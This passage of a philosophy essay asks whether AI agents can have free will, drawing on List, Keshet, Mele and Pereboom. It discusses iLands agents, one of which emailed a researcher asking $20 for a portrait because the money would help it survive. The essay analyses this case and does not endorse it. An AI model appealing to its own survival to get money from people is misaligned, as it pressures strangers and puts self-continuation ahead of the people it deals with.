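The drone is weak evidence because it is fictional and its abilities are assumed. Voyager is a better example because people have built and run it. It chooses its own tasks, but its prompt sets the overall aim of discovering as many different things as possible. Martela can answer that List's conditions don't require an agent to choose its final goals.

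Keshet does not discuss Martela, but he rejects claims of this kind. In his view, the free will that matters for responsibility requires an agent to treat its acts as its own and to answer for them. Someone who makes a promise understands that she has committed herself, and can later recognise that she has broken it. A thermometer that shows the wrong temperature has malfunctioned but hasn't made a mistake in this sense, because the reading means something only to the people who use it. He thinks the same is true of a language model's words. He denies that a model has weighed reasons and endorsed one when it writes out several lines of reasoning and a program picks the most common answer.

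He is right that random sampling can't turn an output into a choice, but his case that nothing else in the model could is weaker. He describes training as predicting the next word in human text, without sampling. That is accurate for the first stage, but not for the reinforcement learning that many models also go through, which by Butlin's standard can teach a model to choose words for their consequences. This doesn't show that the model understands a commitment, but a description of how it picks the next word can't rule this out, just as a description of a person's neurons firing can't rule out that the person understands a promise.

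Part of the dispute comes from using "free will" for two purposes. Martela uses it to explain and predict what a system does, while Keshet uses it to ask whether anyone can hold the system responsible. List says that free will in his sense is necessary for moral responsibility but not sufficient, since a responsible agent must also be capable of moral thought. On that view, Voyager could choose freely which tool to make and still not be responsible for anything.

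### When somebody implants the goal

A designer who gives a machine the goal of surviving has decided what it will pursue before it does anything. Alfred Mele's 2006 zygote argument examines a similar case in a human. A goddess called Diana lives in a deterministic universe and knows everything about its state and laws. She assembles a fertilised egg atom by atom, because she has worked out that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who will do a particular thing thirty years later. Ernie grows up normally, reasons well and has no compulsions. When the day comes, he thinks the matter over and does what Diana wanted.

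The argument then runs as follows:

1. Ernie does not act freely, because Diana arranged the whole thing.
2. In every way that matters to freedom, Ernie is like anyone else in a deterministic universe, where conditions before people's birth settle all their acts.
3. So nobody in a deterministic universe acts freely.

Mele doesn't endorse the conclusion himself, but he thinks compatibilists have to answer the argument.

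Derk Pereboom uses four cases to reach the same conclusion. In each of them, a man called Plum commits a murder for selfish reasons while meeting the usual compatibilist conditions. The table adds a rough counterpart for the forager:

| Case | Why Plum reasons selfishly | Forager |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neuroscientists intervene in his brain as he deliberates | An operator adjusts its drives before each move |
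| 2 | Neuroscientists programmed him at the start of his life | A designer writes in a survival goal and leaves |
| 3 | His community trained him when he was too young to resist | A trainer rewards it for surviving |
| 4 | Ordinary causes determined his character, and nobody planned it | Selection produces habits that keep it running |

Pereboom expects readers to agree that Plum is not responsible in case 1. He sees no relevant difference between each case and the next, so he concludes that Plum isn't responsible in case 4 either. Compatibilists have to find a relevant difference or accept that Plum is responsible even when neuroscientists intervene.

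The first two cases may differ in a way that matters. *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* argues that someone who is directly manipulated loses the ability to act intentionally, not just freely. If so, Plum in case 1 may not be acting at all, and the verdict on him needn't carry over to case 2, where he does his own reasoning. This matters for machines because a designer who writes in a survival goal does not usually go on to choose every move, so most designed goals resemble case 2 or 3.

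Another reply is that evolution and upbringing gave people their goals too, so if goals from outside rule out freedom, nobody is free. Pereboom would accept that people lack the free will needed for anyone to deserve blame. But someone who thinks people are free can't deny freedom to a machine merely because its goals came from outside, though the machine might still lack freedom for other reasons.

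Diana's plan seems more likely to affect who is to blame for what Ernie does than whether he is free. She can share the blame, but many people will feel that she also makes him less free, because she uses him as a tool and evolution doesn't use anyone. Suppose, though, that lightning, which can't be blamed for anything, strikes a swamp and happens to assemble exactly the same egg. Ernie then has the same body, life and thoughts, and he does the same thing for the same reasons. If he is free in this version but not in Diana's, his freedom depends on the motives of someone he never met, which is hard to believe.

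A designer's intention matters more if the designer stays in control. Parents may bring up a daughter to be ambitious, but she can later decide that ambition isn't worth it. If they could reset her character whenever she wavered, her ambition would continue to depend on what they wanted. A company may be able to exert similar control over a language-model agent by changing the agent's instructions or retraining the model. A forager that can never revise its survival goal is also less free than the daughter, even if its designer has long since left.

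Unlike Diana, designers also rarely plan an agent's individual acts. PawLogic wanted its iLands agents to earn tokens, but its co-founder said she had not expected them to look for research partners. In that respect the company resembled a parent who pushes a child towards a goal without planning each step.

Replacing an existing goal raises a separate problem. Suppose a forager has been moving stones for 1,000 steps, and someone overwrites that goal with survival. Many compatibilists think that brainwashing takes away a person's freedom because it bypasses her ability to judge new values by the ones she already has. Something similar happens to the forager, if it had goals of its own. The problem doesn't arise for a forager built to survive from the start, because it had no earlier goals to override.

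### One email under each account

These accounts disagree sharply about a single act. Take the email in which an iLands agent offered Toby Walsh a portrait for $20 and wrote that the money would help it survive. Most of the accounts don't discuss such emails, so the table applies their conditions:

| Account | Was sending it free? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Walter | Yes, in his weak sense | An observer could not have predicted it |
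| Lloyd | His test doesn't decide | Passing would show only that the agent probably believes it is free |
| Incompatibilists who think people are free | Almost certainly not | The choice was either determined or partly random, and randomness alone is not control |
| Frankfurt | Probably not | Nothing indicates that the agent cared which of its wants moved it |
| Farnsworth | No | The agent doesn't build itself, and people chose its goal |
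| List and Martela | Possibly | It depends on whether the agent's goals made the difference |
| Keshet | No | The agent can't take the offer as its own commitment |
| Pereboom | No | People's emails aren't free in the relevant sense either |

Describing the agent's goal as survival doesn't strengthen its case on any of these accounts. An offer to paint a portrait for the pleasure of painting would get the same verdicts. Frankfurt's verdict might even be more favourable if the agent had considered begging and rejected it because it didn't want to be moved by a need for money.

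Of List's verdicts, "possibly" is the one experiments could do most to settle. An investigator could restore the agent to its state just before the email and change one thing at a time. If the agent still asks for money when earning is no longer part of its purpose and its balance is large, a goal of raising money is a poor explanation for the email. If it stops asking, the investigator should restore the goal and the low balance, reword the instructions without changing their meaning, and replace Walsh with another researcher. An agent that still asks for money under most of these variations is probably acting on a stable goal. If small changes in wording determine whether it asks, the goal doesn't control the emails in List's sense.

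Even a good result would not make the agent responsible for the email. On List's account, it would also need to be capable of moral thought, such as understanding why a stranger might object to the appeal. Keshet leaves responsibility with the people and institutions that design, deploy and use such systems. On either view, Walsh should address any complaint to PawLogic or to the user who created the agent.
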